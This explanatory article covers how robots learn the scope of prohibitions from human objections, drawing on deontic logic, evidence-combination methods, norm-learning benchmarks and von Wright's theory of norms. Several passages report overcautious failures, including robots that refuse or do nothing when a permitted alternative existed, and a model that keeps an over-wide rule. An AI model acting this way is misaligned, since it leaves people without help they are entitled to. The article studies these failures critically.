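# How far a learned norm reaches: tying a robot's prohibitions to situations, places, roles and kinds of agent

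## What is a learned norm, and what is its scope?

In robotics, a learned norm is a social rule that a robot learns from the people around it, rather than one its programmers wrote. The robot may learn it by watching people, following their instructions or noting their objections. The norm's scope is the set of situations, places, roles and agents to which it applies. Roboticists want robots to learn such norms in homes, hospitals and care homes. Much of the difficulty is in learning the scope, because people who object to something seldom say where, when and to whom the objection applies.

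In 2023, MultiCare Health System, of Tacoma, Washington, introduced five-foot, 300-pound delivery robots called Moxi to carry supplies and lab samples in hospitals. By 2025 it had suspended the programme. According to the Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, nurses called the robots "annoying" and said they got in the way, while administrators said they made no financial sense.

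Suppose that a delivery robot on some other ward has an arm, and that collecting used cups is one of its jobs. It reaches for a mug on the ward desk and a nurse says "Don't do that!" She may mean any of the following:

- Not this mug. It is still half full, and any other mug may go.
- Not things that belong to somebody. Paper cups are fair game, but a colleague's scarf is not.
- Not at this desk, where the patients' notes lie open. In the kitchen the robot may clear what it finds.
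- Not during rounds. In an hour nobody will care.
- Not robots. The cleaner takes mugs from the desk every evening and no one minds.
- Not anyone. On this ward people wash their own mugs.

A rebuke, meaning a person's objection to something a robot is doing or has just done, is about one action at one moment, and all six readings fit that moment equally well. They differ in what they prohibit later, when the robot finds a paper cup at the same desk or the same mug in the kitchen, or when a second robot arrives. The nurse may also mean several of them at once, for example that no robot should be at this desk during rounds.

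### Norms, preferences, goals and values

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not to do an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (prevalence) and enough of them demand it of each other (normative demand). The definition does not require punishment, so a rule that a community kept so well that nobody ever had to enforce it would still be a norm.

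The demand condition separates norms from preferences, goals and collective habits. Taking milk in coffee is common, but nobody insists that others do it, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of everyone in the shop. Goals and collective habits also lack this demand. The robot may aim to empty the desk by noon, for example, but nobody else on the ward has to share that aim. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than norms, since each covers many kinds of action across many contexts. Respect for the staff is a value, and leaving their mugs alone might be one of the norms that serve it.

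On this definition, the nurse's words are only evidence of a norm. If her colleagues would back her up, the robot has learned a rule of the ward. If she merely likes to keep her mug within reach, it has learned her preference, which it should apply only to her. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *LUDIUS*, a test of AI models that control a robot in simulated households. Their household rules apply to everyone who meets the stated conditions, while a preference belongs to one resident. A robot fails if it serves one resident according to another's preference. It also fails if it treats something as a routine after a single observation, because the test requires at least two observations.

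Norms come in at least three types. A prohibition forbids an action, an obligation (which Malle and colleagues call a "prescription") requires one, and a permission allows one without requiring it. In a robot's planning, an obligation adds a new goal, a permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. Permissions are especially relevant to scope because they mark where a prohibition stops applying. For example, if a robot that was told not to clear a desk learns that it may do so after rounds, it also learns that the prohibition doesn't apply then.

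Demand also has degrees, from what people frown upon to what they forbid outright. A sharp tone from the nurse is some evidence that a norm is strong, but much weaker evidence that it applies widely. A hospital may strictly forbid anyone to touch one sterile tray in one room, and only mildly discourage running throughout the building.

Malle and colleagues distinguish three things that ordinary speech conflates. The norm exists if the community meets the two conditions. An agent represents the norm if it knows that the community meets them, and it complies if it tries to follow the instruction because it knows this. A robot that leaves the mug alone only because its arm has jammed is therefore not complying with the norm. A learned norm is a representation that may or may not match the community's norm, and it can be right about the action but wrong about the scope.

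Rebukes are unusually important evidence of prohibitions. People can learn norms from explicit instruction, from patterns of behaviour, from the good and bad results of what others do, and from approval or disapproval. Patterns of behaviour provide little evidence of prohibitions because, as Malle and colleagues observe, people who comply with a prohibition usually produce no behaviour to watch. An observer would learn little from seeing forty people walk past a mug without taking it, but one "Don't do that!" reveals the prohibition at once. The rebuke still leaves both the action and the context underspecified, a problem that Malle and colleagues find even in deliberate instruction.

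### The dimensions of scope

Malle and colleagues use "context" to mean whatever determines which norms are in force: the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. In early work they asked people to name the obligations that held in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the obligations named were specific to one scene. They report this result only briefly, and it concerns obligations rather than prohibitions, but it is evidence against having robots apply every learned norm everywhere by default. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, also treats human norms as context-specific and uncertain, and proposes a formal notation that represents both properties.

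Place is the easiest dimension to picture. A rule may hold at one desk, in one room, on a ward or throughout the hospital, and each of these places contains the one before it. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, used ethnographic data from a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot to study how organisational factors shaped its reception. According to Boinot's summary of their findings in *A robot as a co-worker?*, relations with the robot were better in the post-natal unit, where emergencies were rarer, staff had less to juggle and someone was always there to load the linen. A complaint from a busy ward is therefore poor evidence of how staff on a quiet ward would view the same robot.

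A norm's time limit can depend on the clock or on an event. Kim and colleagues, for example, use a household rule that bans speakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., which a robot can check against its own clock. A rule about rounds is harder to check, because rounds may start at nine one day and at half past ten the next. If the robot is rebuked during rounds at nine o'clock, it has to guess whether the rule applies to rounds or to that hour.

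Situation covers the remaining circumstances: the objects involved, their owners, who is nearby and what they are doing. Kim and colleagues include a rule that nobody handles a certain glass carafe, and another that nobody speaks to a person on a work call. Whether a prohibition covers only "this mug" or all "owned things" is also a matter of situation, because it depends on which fact about the mug prompted the objection.

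A role is a social position, such as nurse, guest or assistant, that carries its own duties and permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that some norms apply to everyone and others only to certain people, such as the responsibilities of leaders. Anyone who enters a community therefore has to learn both what each rule forbids and whom it applies to. Malle and colleagues describe a learner that ignores roles. It sees thirty people in a classroom behave one way and one person behave another, and concludes that the teacher is breaking the rules.

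The last dimension is agent class, the kind of agent that a norm may bind: one robot, one model of robot, all robots, or all persons and robots. Role and agent class are easy to confuse because the same robot has both. If the nurse objects to the robot as a porter, she objects to human porters as well, but if she objects to it as a robot, her objection also covers the cleaning robot, which is not a porter. Rules for robots alone do not quite fit the definition, because Malle and colleagues mean demands that members of a community make of each other, and here people make demands of machines that so far make none in return. It still seems reasonable to call such a rule a norm, provided that people on the ward expect robots in general to follow it.

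*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can learn unfamiliar norms. Its 50 arbitrary rules, set in simulated places such as a café and a post office, make several of these dimensions concrete. Some rules depend only on where an agent steps, and some on how or when it moves. Others depend on what the other agents are doing, such as how the queue bends. Still others govern who gets a scarce seat or door, which may depend on the agent's social group.

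If each of the five dimensions had just three settings (narrow, medium and wide), the nurse's three words would be compatible with 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different rules.

### Whom a norm binds, and which robots must know it

A norm's subject is the agent or class of agents it binds. The subject often differs from the set of robots that need to learn the norm, because a robot may need to learn a norm that does not bind it, and a norm may bind agents that do not need to learn it.

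A robot may need to know a rule that doesn't bind it in order to predict what another robot will do. Suppose one robot on the ward carries chemotherapy drugs and must therefore stay out of the staff kitchen, while the others may come and go freely. If another robot plans to hand it a tray in the kitchen and has no record of the rule, that robot will wait there for a partner that never arrives. Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically* likewise notes that knowing a community's norms makes its members far more predictable to one another. A robot also has reason to know many rules that bind only humans, such as the hour at which visitors must leave.

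The opposite mismatch is probably more common. Suppose the nurse meant that no robot should clear this desk, and her colleagues agree. The norm then applies to every robot on the ward, but only one of them heard her. If a second robot reaches for the mug that night, it breaks the norm even though it has no record of it. If the two belong to a fleet, a set of robots that one operator can update together, the operator could pass the correction on to the second robot. Both robots would then know the norm, which already applied to both.

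Confusing the two questions produces bad designs. If an engineer sends the kitchen rule to all the robots to help them avoid one robot, but stores it in each as a rule about itself, the whole fleet is barred from the kitchen. Another engineer might keep the desk rule only in the robot that heard it, because the nurse was speaking to that robot. This wrongly uses which robot was present to decide whom the rule is about. Any record of a learned norm needs to list the norm's subject separately from the machines that hold a copy.

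### What a wrong scope costs

If the robot draws the scope too narrowly, it repeats the offence. It leaves this mug alone but takes the next one, and the nurse has to object again. If it draws the scope too widely, it stops being useful, or it turns one person's wish into a rule for everybody. Kim and colleagues score both as failures. When the glass carafe is off limits and a resident asks for water, the robot fails if it picks up the carafe. It also fails if it refuses or does nothing, because it could have used a plastic jug.

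Current AI models are much better at keeping a rule within its limits once they have it than at working the rule out. In the episodes of *LUDIUS* about one family's stated customs for the Korean New Year, the best models succeeded 87% of the time. When Kim and colleagues reversed the customs in 11 episodes, so that children ate before their elders, 56 of the 57 passes under the original rules remained passes, which shows that the models were not simply relying on prior knowledge of such customs.

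Li and colleagues withheld the rule, and the results were much worse. A newcomer controlled by a model spent 200 steps among simulated agents, saw who was publicly sanctioned, and then had to complete a task without breaking the hidden norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of trials, although it finished 95.7% of the tasks ignoring violations. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of trials, and in 90.7% when it was given the norm. Human participants reached 88%, but that figure takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the task is solvable but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

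Real wards offer more clues than a grid of arbitrary rules. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested familiar norms in scenes that showed the relevant evidence, such as a queue or somebody else's belongings, but left the rule out of the instruction. Three slightly older models reached the goal in 67.4% of cases and followed the norm in 24.7%. One of the models improved more when given a description of the relevant parts of the scene than when given a selection of general norms. This suggests the models knew the rules well enough but failed to notice that one applied.

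A robot that takes too much is also more likely to be corrected than one that refrains too much, because hardly anyone tells a machine that it could have taken the mug after all. To discover its mistake, the overcautious robot would usually have to notice other agents doing the supposedly forbidden thing without any objection, and models seem to be bad at this. Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It kept that belief while others came closer 173 times without penalty, and revised it only after it was penalised itself. This was a single run, in a setting where sanctions are immediate and visible to all. On a ward, where disapproval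 may be no more than a look, an overly wide norm could last even longer. The night staff, who might have been glad to have their mugs cleared, would have no way of knowing that the robot had stopped because a colleague on the day shift once told it to.

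## How is a prohibition tied to a situation or a place?

If the nurse's ban should last no longer than her shift, the robot has to store it together with the conditions under which it holds. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, has several notations for this. They give the same results in ordinary cases but differ when the condition is false, when there is an exception, or when the robot has already broken the rule.

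### Putting the condition in front

The simplest notation is C → F(A), "if context C, then action A is forbidden". F, O and P are deontic operators, the parts of a formal norm that mark an action as forbidden, obligatory or permitted. If the nurse meant that nobody should clear the desk during rounds, the robot stores rounds → F(clear).

The problem is the arrow, which in elementary logic stands for material implication. A material implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. There are no rounds at three in the afternoon, so rounds → F(clear) is true then, but so are rounds → O(clear) and every other sentence that begins with "rounds →". A robot planning the next morning's work that afternoon could not tell the nurse's rule from its opposite.

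Exceptions cause a different problem. A material implication stays true when conditions are added to its first part, so the rule about rounds forbids clearing the desk during rounds even when coffee is spilling over the patients' notes. To prevent this, a designer would have to write "rounds, and no spill, and no fire" into the condition, and could go on adding exceptions indefinitely.

The best-known difficulty is what to do after a breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a promise to help a friend, where k is keeping the promise and a is apologising. You ought to keep the promise (O(k)). It ought to be that, if you keep it, you don't apologise (O(k → ¬a)). If you break it, you ought to apologise (¬k → O(a)). You break it (¬k). All four statements can plainly be true together, but the first two imply a duty not to apologise (O(¬a))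 and the last two imply a duty to apologise (O(a)), and standard deontic logic rules out having both. A robot that already has the mug in its gripper likewise needs a rule for what to do next.

Tying a norm to a condition is an old problem in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally was the first to build conditional oughts from a one-place operator and a material conditional, and Georg Henrik von Wright's similar attempts in 1951 failed. Malle and colleagues also reject the material conditional for robot norms, and cite Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paper on duties that arise when another duty is breached.

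### Making the context part of the operator

Their alternative is D(A, C), where D stands for any deontic operator and relates an action A directly to a context C. The context is no longer a premise that is true or false at a given moment.

Logicians usually interpret such two-place operators by ranking possible situations from better to worse. Clearing the desk is forbidden given rounds if nobody clears it in the best situations with rounds. The time of day no longer matters, because it doesn't change the ranking. The ranking also allows exceptions. In the best situations with both rounds and a coffee spill, somebody may well clear the desk, and the general rule still stands. Breaches are handled the same way. In the best situations where the robot has taken the mug, it puts the mug back.

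The drawback is that a robot using the two-place operator can no longer conclude that it must not clear the desk just from knowing that there are rounds, as it could with the plain arrow. It first has to establish that nothing else about the situation, such as a spill, lifts the prohibition.

Another solution keeps the arrow and weakens it. In defeasible deontic logic, as *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains, the conclusion of a strict rule always follows, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule typically follows unless there is evidence to the contrary. That evidence may be a conflicting rule, or a "defeater", which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one of its own. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses this logic to encode laws for robots, as a set of facts, a set of rules and a relation that ranks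 some rules above others. The ward would need two rules:

- r1: if there are rounds, then typically the robot must not clear the desk.
- r2: if there are rounds and a spill, then typically the robot may clear the desk.

The designer ranks r2 above r1. The notation also has a compensatory operator, ⊗, which lists fallbacks in order, such as "leave the mug ⊗ put it back". This gives the robot something to do after a breach without creating the contradiction. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and a nurse who rebukes the robot by shouting "Don't do that!" hasn't said which of its other rules her ban overrides.

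None of these notations represents uncertainty about the rule itself. Malle and colleagues suggest letting the operator take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), with a confidence interval. The value can then express weak and strong norms, and the interval shows how much people agree. When a robot has heard only three words, it matters more how much evidence the robot has that a norm exists at all.

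### How much evidence is there?

Sarathy and colleagues, in 2017, attached an uncertainty interval to the operator. This is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that give the least and the greatest support the evidence lends to a norm. Their example is a library:

| Norm in the library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] |
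| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] |

The centre of the interval is the best single estimate, and the width shows how much evidence is missing. The agent in the example is almost sure about yelling, fairly sure that nobody has to talk, and undecided about whether talking is forbidden. Sarathy and colleagues describe the last interval as wider than the one above it, but both have a width of 0.3 and differ only in position. An interval near the middle can mean divided evidence as well as little evidence.

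The numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that differs from ordinary probability in how it represents ignorance. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers to a question, such as whether the ward forbids clearing the desk. A robot that knows nothing would usually give yes and no 0.5 each, as it would after hearing fifty nurses on each side. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the robot can also put some of the weight on the set "yes or no", which leaves that part uncommitted to either answer.

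Suppose the robot puts 0.6 on yes, 0.1 on no and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The *belief* in the ban is the weight that definitely supports it, here 0.6. The *plausibility* is all the weight that doesn't count against it, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The interval is [0.6, 0.9]. Total ignorance is [0, 1], and evenly split answers from a hundred nurses would be close to [0.5, 0.5].

When a new piece of evidence arrives, the robot takes a weighted average of its old interval and what the new evidence alone would indicate:

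new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new evidence

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A large p₁ makes for a stubborn robot, and a large p₂ for a gullible one. If the robot treats each piece of evidence as certain, a rebuke has a belief and a plausibility of 1, and an explicit permission has 0 for both. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.3, the ban on clearing the desk develops as follows:

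| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| A nurse objects | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 |
| A second nurse objects | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 |
| A third says "go ahead" | 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.357 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

The first two rows of evidence raise belief in the ban, as they should, and plausibility stays at 1 because nobody has contradicted the ban. The permission then lowers both numbers.

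Two features of the rule are questionable. When the evidence is certain, the width shrinks by the same factor at every step (1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343), whether or not the sources agree, so a robot that hears only contradictions still ends up with a narrow interval. The result also depends on the order of the remarks. If the permission had come before the two rebukes, the same three remarks would have produced [0.51, 0.853] instead of [0.357, 0.7]. This dependence on order is sensible if the ward has changed its rule, but unhelpful if the nurses merely happened to walk past in that order. Sarathy and colleagues present order effects as something a designer can tune.

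They also tested what happens when a learner is uncertain about its location. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom and learned what was permitted in each from real people's answers. One agent always had its correct location. The other was uncertain near the doorway and counted its observations there towards both rooms. 42% of the people asked had said that talking was permitted in the library. The first agent's final interval, [0.27, 0.64], contains that figure. The uncertain agent's interval, [0.57, 0.78], is narrower and excludes it. That agent had counted talk from the boardroom as evidence about the library, and the extra observations narrowed its interval, even though its uncertainty about location should have widened it. These were single runs, but the mechanism is general.

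### How closely people tie norms to scenes

All of these notations assume that norms belong to contexts. The evidence for this comes from two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the generation study, as Sarathy and colleagues describe it, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path, and typed what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Of the seven most common prescriptions for each of eight scenes, 95% came up in only one scene, which is the figure mentioned earlier. For permissions the share was 84%. In the detection study, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, seven from the top answers for that scene and seven from the top answers for other scenes.

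Sarathy and colleagues don't report what share of prohibitions were unique to one scene. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) is a fuller report that does, based on a generation study with 119 participants. Among the top ten norms for each of eight scenes, 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of prohibitions were. More than half of the leading prohibitions were shared by at least two scenes. A replication with 120 people for each type of norm found the same gap. So did a version that asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", which makes it unlikely that the word "not" had confused people.

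The detection study found a similar pattern. People accepted 95% of the prescriptions that belonged to the scene and 51% of those taken from elsewhere. For prohibitions, the figures were 83% and 68%. The study also reports d′, which measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, with 0 meaning not at all. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the purposes the two kinds of norm serve. People entering a library benefit from being reminded of what they should do there, but reminding them of everything they shouldn't do would waste effort, since most of it would never have crossed their minds. A prohibition becomes relevant when somebody is considering the action. Some beaches permit nudity and others need a rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. The reaction times fit this account reasonably well.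 People were about a quarter of a second faster to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene than one that didn't, which suggests that the picture had already brought it to mind. They were slightly slower to accept a prohibition that belonged to the scene than one that didn't, which the researchers could not explain.

This suggests that if a robot has to guess before anyone tells it more, a "don't" is more likely than a "do" to apply in the next room. The guess could still be wrong. The eight scenes were all public, the norms were for people, and the researchers had removed some borrowed norms that would have been absurd in any other scene, which probably raised the 68%. A list of things one isn't allowed to do in a restaurant is also likely to contain familiar, general rules, whereas a rebuke to a robot often concerns something nobody had thought to forbid.

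People also rarely tell a robot that it refrains too much. The most defensible default seems to be to apply a prohibition widely but weakly. The robot could count the nurse's rebuke at the full weight of 0.3 for the desk, which gives [0.3, 1], and at perhaps 0.1 for the kitchen, which gives [0.1, 1]. It would then ask before clearing the kitchen, and a single "yes, go ahead" at full weight would lower the kitchen interval to [0.07, 0.7]. Like the unsure agent in the doorway, the robot would divide its evidence between rooms, because it doesn't know which rooms the nurse had in mind.

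The findings also suggest that a robot could load a room's obligations when it enters, and search for prohibitions on a particular action, such as picking up a mug, once its plan includes that action. In 2019, Malle and colleagues warned that checking every possible plan against every norm could lead to a "computational explosion", and proposed guiding the robot mainly by the obligations of its current context.

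### Learning scene norms by being told

Two systems from 2020 and 2021 apply these ideas with human teachers. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that learns norms from simple English sentences. It stores each one as a *norm frame*, a record with four slots: the context, the behaviour, the evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and the prevalence (from "continuously" to "never"). Because evaluation and prevalence have separate slots, the program can learn both that people often cheat and that they shouldn't. The frame has no slot for whom the norm binds.

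The program translates "should not", "cannot" and "do not" as impermissible, "can" and "may" as optional, and a bare command such as "Sit in church" as obligatory. If it finds no context in the sentence, it uses the most general location in its knowledge base, so the norm applies everywhere. That is right for "You should not steal" but wrong for a librarian's "Do not eat". The program gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It counts a norm as believed when the middle of the interval reaches 0.9, so one instruction, at [0.9, 1], is enough. With the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 used above, a robot would need five rebukes to pass the same threshold. The program would fail on the nurse's "Don't do that!" because the sentence doesn't name a behaviour.

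Olson and Forbus combine evidence with Dempster's original rule, which multiplies the sources' weights, discards the part where the sources contradict each other and rescales the rest. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Two prohibitions and one permission, each weighted 0.9, give the prohibition an interval of about [0.91, 0.92]. The majority therefore wins decisively, whereas the averaging rule left the robot close to undecided.

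In their own example, a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus, two friends say that you should not, a stranger says that you should, and a sign allows it. The program ends with an interval of about [0.47, 0.48] for both "optional" and "impermissible". These intervals are very narrow, even though the five sources conflict so much that the rule discards 99.8% of the combined weight. A person would probably suspect that the speakers had different buses or different food in mind. The program cannot account for this possibility because it merges all statements with the same behaviour and context before it weighs them.

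In tests, the program recognised all 100 sentences that expressed a norm and wrongly reacted to 4 of 135 that didn't. It then answered all 94 questions about the norms those sentences had stated, which shows that it stored them correctly. The tests did not check whether it would apply them in the right places.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, through ten real rooms on the Penn State campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each room, Pepper turned its head for 20 seconds to film, then either named the type of room or declared it unknown. A person then typed the correct answer. Pepper was right about four of the five rooms whose type was new to it, and four of the five whose type it had already seen.

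Pepper then asked yes/no questions about six things it could do, such as talking loudly, watching through its camera or walking. The design allows for questions about what is forbidden, obligatory or permitted in each new scene, but in the experiment Pepper asked only about permission. Ayub and Wagner set a limit of three questions per place to avoid annoying the human. Pepper learned, for example, that it may talk loudly in kitchens but not in libraries, and that it may not use its camera in bathrooms.

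Tying norms to scene types can hide differences between rooms of the same type. Pepper asked three questions at each of ten places, but the thirty answers fill only 24 combinations of action and room type. The other six questions must have been repeats, asked in the second room of a type. All six times, Pepper got the opposite answer to the one it had got in the first room. Quiet talk, for instance, was not permitted in one library but was permitted in the other. The contradictions may not reflect any difference between the rooms, because the experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of human norms, in which people disagreed. Pepper could not find out whether the rooms differed, because it stored both answers under "library". It had also treated the first answer as certain, [0, 0], after asking only once. Ayub and Wagner left for later how the robot should use such norms to choose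 an action.

### Recognising when the norm applies

A stored condition is useful only if the robot notices when it holds. Malle and colleagues describe two ways the robot could do this. It may collect enough features to decide that it is in a library, and then activate all the norms for libraries. Or it may react to single features, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, without ever deciding what kind of place it is in. It would then rely on the right features occurring together in the world.

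A robot that chooses its norms by recognising the whole context can get many of them wrong at once. If it mistakes a classroom for an office, it applies every office norm, including those for actions that nobody would have complained about. Pepper misjudged two places out of ten. Even a correct label can be too coarse, for example when a ward holds a birthday party in the meeting room. A robot that reacts to single features makes smaller and stranger errors. If bookshelves trigger "be quiet", it will whisper in a living room. If a mug triggers "leave it alone", it will refuse to unload the dishwasher. It will also miss any norm that depends on a combination of features, such as a rule to stop clearing only when a mug and a doctor are both at the desk during rounds.

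The robot can use each method to check the other. A few norms triggered by obvious objects narrow down what the context could be, and the robot can use a guess about the context to decide what else to look for. Malle and colleagues also recommended keeping robots to places with few contexts, such as a nursing home. In 2019 they thought machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what, in which role and in which space. Models that interpret images and language together have since made this more feasible, though less than one might expect.

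Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, note that the same arrangement of people can call for different behaviour in different rooms. In a crowded living room a robot may serve food or start a conversation, while in a crowded meeting room it should do neither. Their system makes two versions of each picture. One shows the room with the people blanked out, along with some extra patches so that the gaps don't reveal where people stood. The other shows only the people, animals and robots against a plain background. Separate networks process the two versions, and a final stage combines the results into scores for how appropriate nine actions would be, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks. The system learns one type of room at a time, and retrains on stored examples from earlier rooms so that learning about meeting rooms doesn't erase what it learned about living rooms.

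Karpinski and colleagues' system outperformed several existing methods on computer-generated scenes of one home and five office spaces, which human raters had scored. Much other work on image recognition tries to make a model ignore the surroundings so that its skills transfer. Karpinski and colleagues point out that this may be counterproductive here, because the surroundings can be part of what makes an action acceptable. However, their system produces scores, not explicit norms. It can rate vacuuming as inappropriate in a particular picture, but it has no stored rule that a nurse could read, limit to rounds or delete.

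General-purpose models can state rules fluently, but the *NormAct* results suggest that they are weak at noticing the relevant facts. In that benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also gave the planners either no hint, a broad hint (such as "traffic rules") or the exact rule. As the hints became more explicit, the planners overlooked the norm less often, and a larger share of the remaining failures came from a conflict between the norm and the goal.

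*NoRA* (2026) directly tests whether models can link actions to reasons. For its 1,420 first-person video clips, a model has to propose reasonable next actions and connect each one to the visible facts that support it. The 12 systems tested often found plausible actions and relevant facts, but they consistently had trouble connecting an action to the right facts. This may do no harm in a single scene. If a robot should leave a mug on a desk because there are open patient notes beside it, but leaves it because the mug is blue, it has still done the right thing. But it will then make mistakes elsewhere, leaving every blue mug alone and clearing white mugs from among patient notes.

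## How is a prohibition tied to a role or a kind of agent?

When a nurse says "Don't do that!" to a robot, she may be objecting to any robot doing it, but none of the notations described so far has a place to record this. D(A, C), the format that Malle and colleagues prefer, has slots for the action and the context but not for the agent that the norm binds.

A robot with such a format in effect reads every norm it learns as "I must not". This does no harm while the robot plans only its own actions and doesn't share what it has learned. But if somebody copies the record to a second robot, "I" then refers to that robot, which is how the kitchen rule described earlier could bar a whole fleet.

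Planning software for a single agent also often leaves out whom a norm binds. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) represents each norm as a tuple that includes a deontic operator, an action that triggers the norm, the action it targets and a deadline. The tuple doesn't include a subject, because the whole set consists of norms "to which the agent is subject". That is enough for one agent, but a tuple read on its own doesn't identify whom it binds.

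### The parts of a prescription

Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* gave a more complete list in 1963. Its fifth chapter, *The Analysis of Norms*, divides a prescription (a command, permission or prohibition that somebody gives to somebody) into six components.

| Component | What it records | In the nurse's rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Ought to, may or must not | Must not |
| Content | The act in question | Taking a mug |
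| Condition of application | What makes the act possible, plus any further condition | A mug within reach, and perhaps rounds |
| Authority | Who gives the prescription (the issuer) | The nurse, perhaps on behalf of the ward |
| Subject | To whom the authority gives it | Unclear |
| Occasion | When it holds | Now, or perhaps always |

Von Wright calls the first three components the "norm-kernel", because other types of norm have them too, and he describes deontic logic as essentially a theory of norm-kernels. This may partly explain why robot formats lack a subject, since their designers borrowed from a logic that was deliberately built without one.

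A prescription is particular with regard to its subject if it addresses one specified individual, and general if it addresses everyone who fits a description, as in "Children under 12 must not work the lift". Von Wright treats a prescription to several named individuals as several particular ones. Suppose a hospital owns three delivery robots. A rule that names robots 1, 2 and 3 binds the same machines as a rule for all the hospital's delivery robots. If the hospital buys a fourth, only the second rule applies to the new robot.

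Prescriptions can also be particular or general with regard to the occasion, and the two distinctions are independent:

| | One occasion | Every occasion |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | "Robot 7, leave that mug for now" | "Robot 7, never take mugs from this desk" |
| All robots | "All robots, clear the corridor now" | "Robots never take mugs from this desk" |

According to von Wright, the jurists William Blackstone and John Austin disagreed about which kind of generality makes something a law or rule. Blackstone seems to have thought that a law must bind a whole community or class of people. For Austin, a master who tells one servant to rise at a certain hour every day has laid down a rule, while a sovereign who orders the whole nation into mourning after a calamity has not. Von Wright agrees with Austin about what the word "rule" covers. On that view, a robot can learn a rule that binds only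 that robot. It also follows that we can't tell how many robots a correction binds from how long it should last.

Some instructions apply to a group without binding any single member. Von Wright's example is a captain who tells the passengers of an overloaded boat that someone ought to leave. No individual passenger has a duty to go, so if the captain is giving the passengers an order, it applies to them as a collective. A nurse who complains that there are too many robots at the desk is likewise speaking to the group. If each robot stores her complaint as "I must not be at the desk", none of them will ever return to it.

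The authority also limits who can be subject to a prohibition. Von Wright doubted that anyone could address a prescription to all of humanity, partly because an authority needs power over its subjects. He was writing about people, but the point also applies to robots on a ward. Even if the nurse says "nobody takes mugs from a desk", her words can hardly bind a robot in another hospital, unless people there demand the same. If the robot records who spoke, it at least has an upper limit on which agents the prohibition covers.

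### The robot's own role and everyone else's

One could move the subject of a norm into its context, so that "British citizens must do this" becomes "everyone must do this if they are British". Von Wright accepts that one could define terms this way, but he keeps such restrictions separate from conditions like "if it starts raining".

For robots, there is also a practical reason to specify who a rule applies to in a separate subject slot instead of in the context. A context is usually a list of facts about the scene, and "there is a delivery robot here" is true for every agent in the room. A cleaning robot standing next to a delivery robot would wrongly conclude that a rule for delivery robots applied to itself. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the condition refer to whichever agent is about to act, and the condition would then function as a subject slot.

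Counting both the agent's own role and the roles of those present as context, as Malle and colleagues do, is reasonable as psychology, but a record that merely lists "visitor" is ambiguous. It could belong to any of these rules:

- Visitors must not enter the drug store.
- Nobody may discuss test results while a visitor is listening.
- Nobody may hand medicines to a visitor.

The visitor is the subject of the rule about the drug store, part of the context in the rule about test results, and the recipient in the rule about medicines. A robot that confuses these might treat the rule about test results as applying only to visitors, and so discuss results in front of them.

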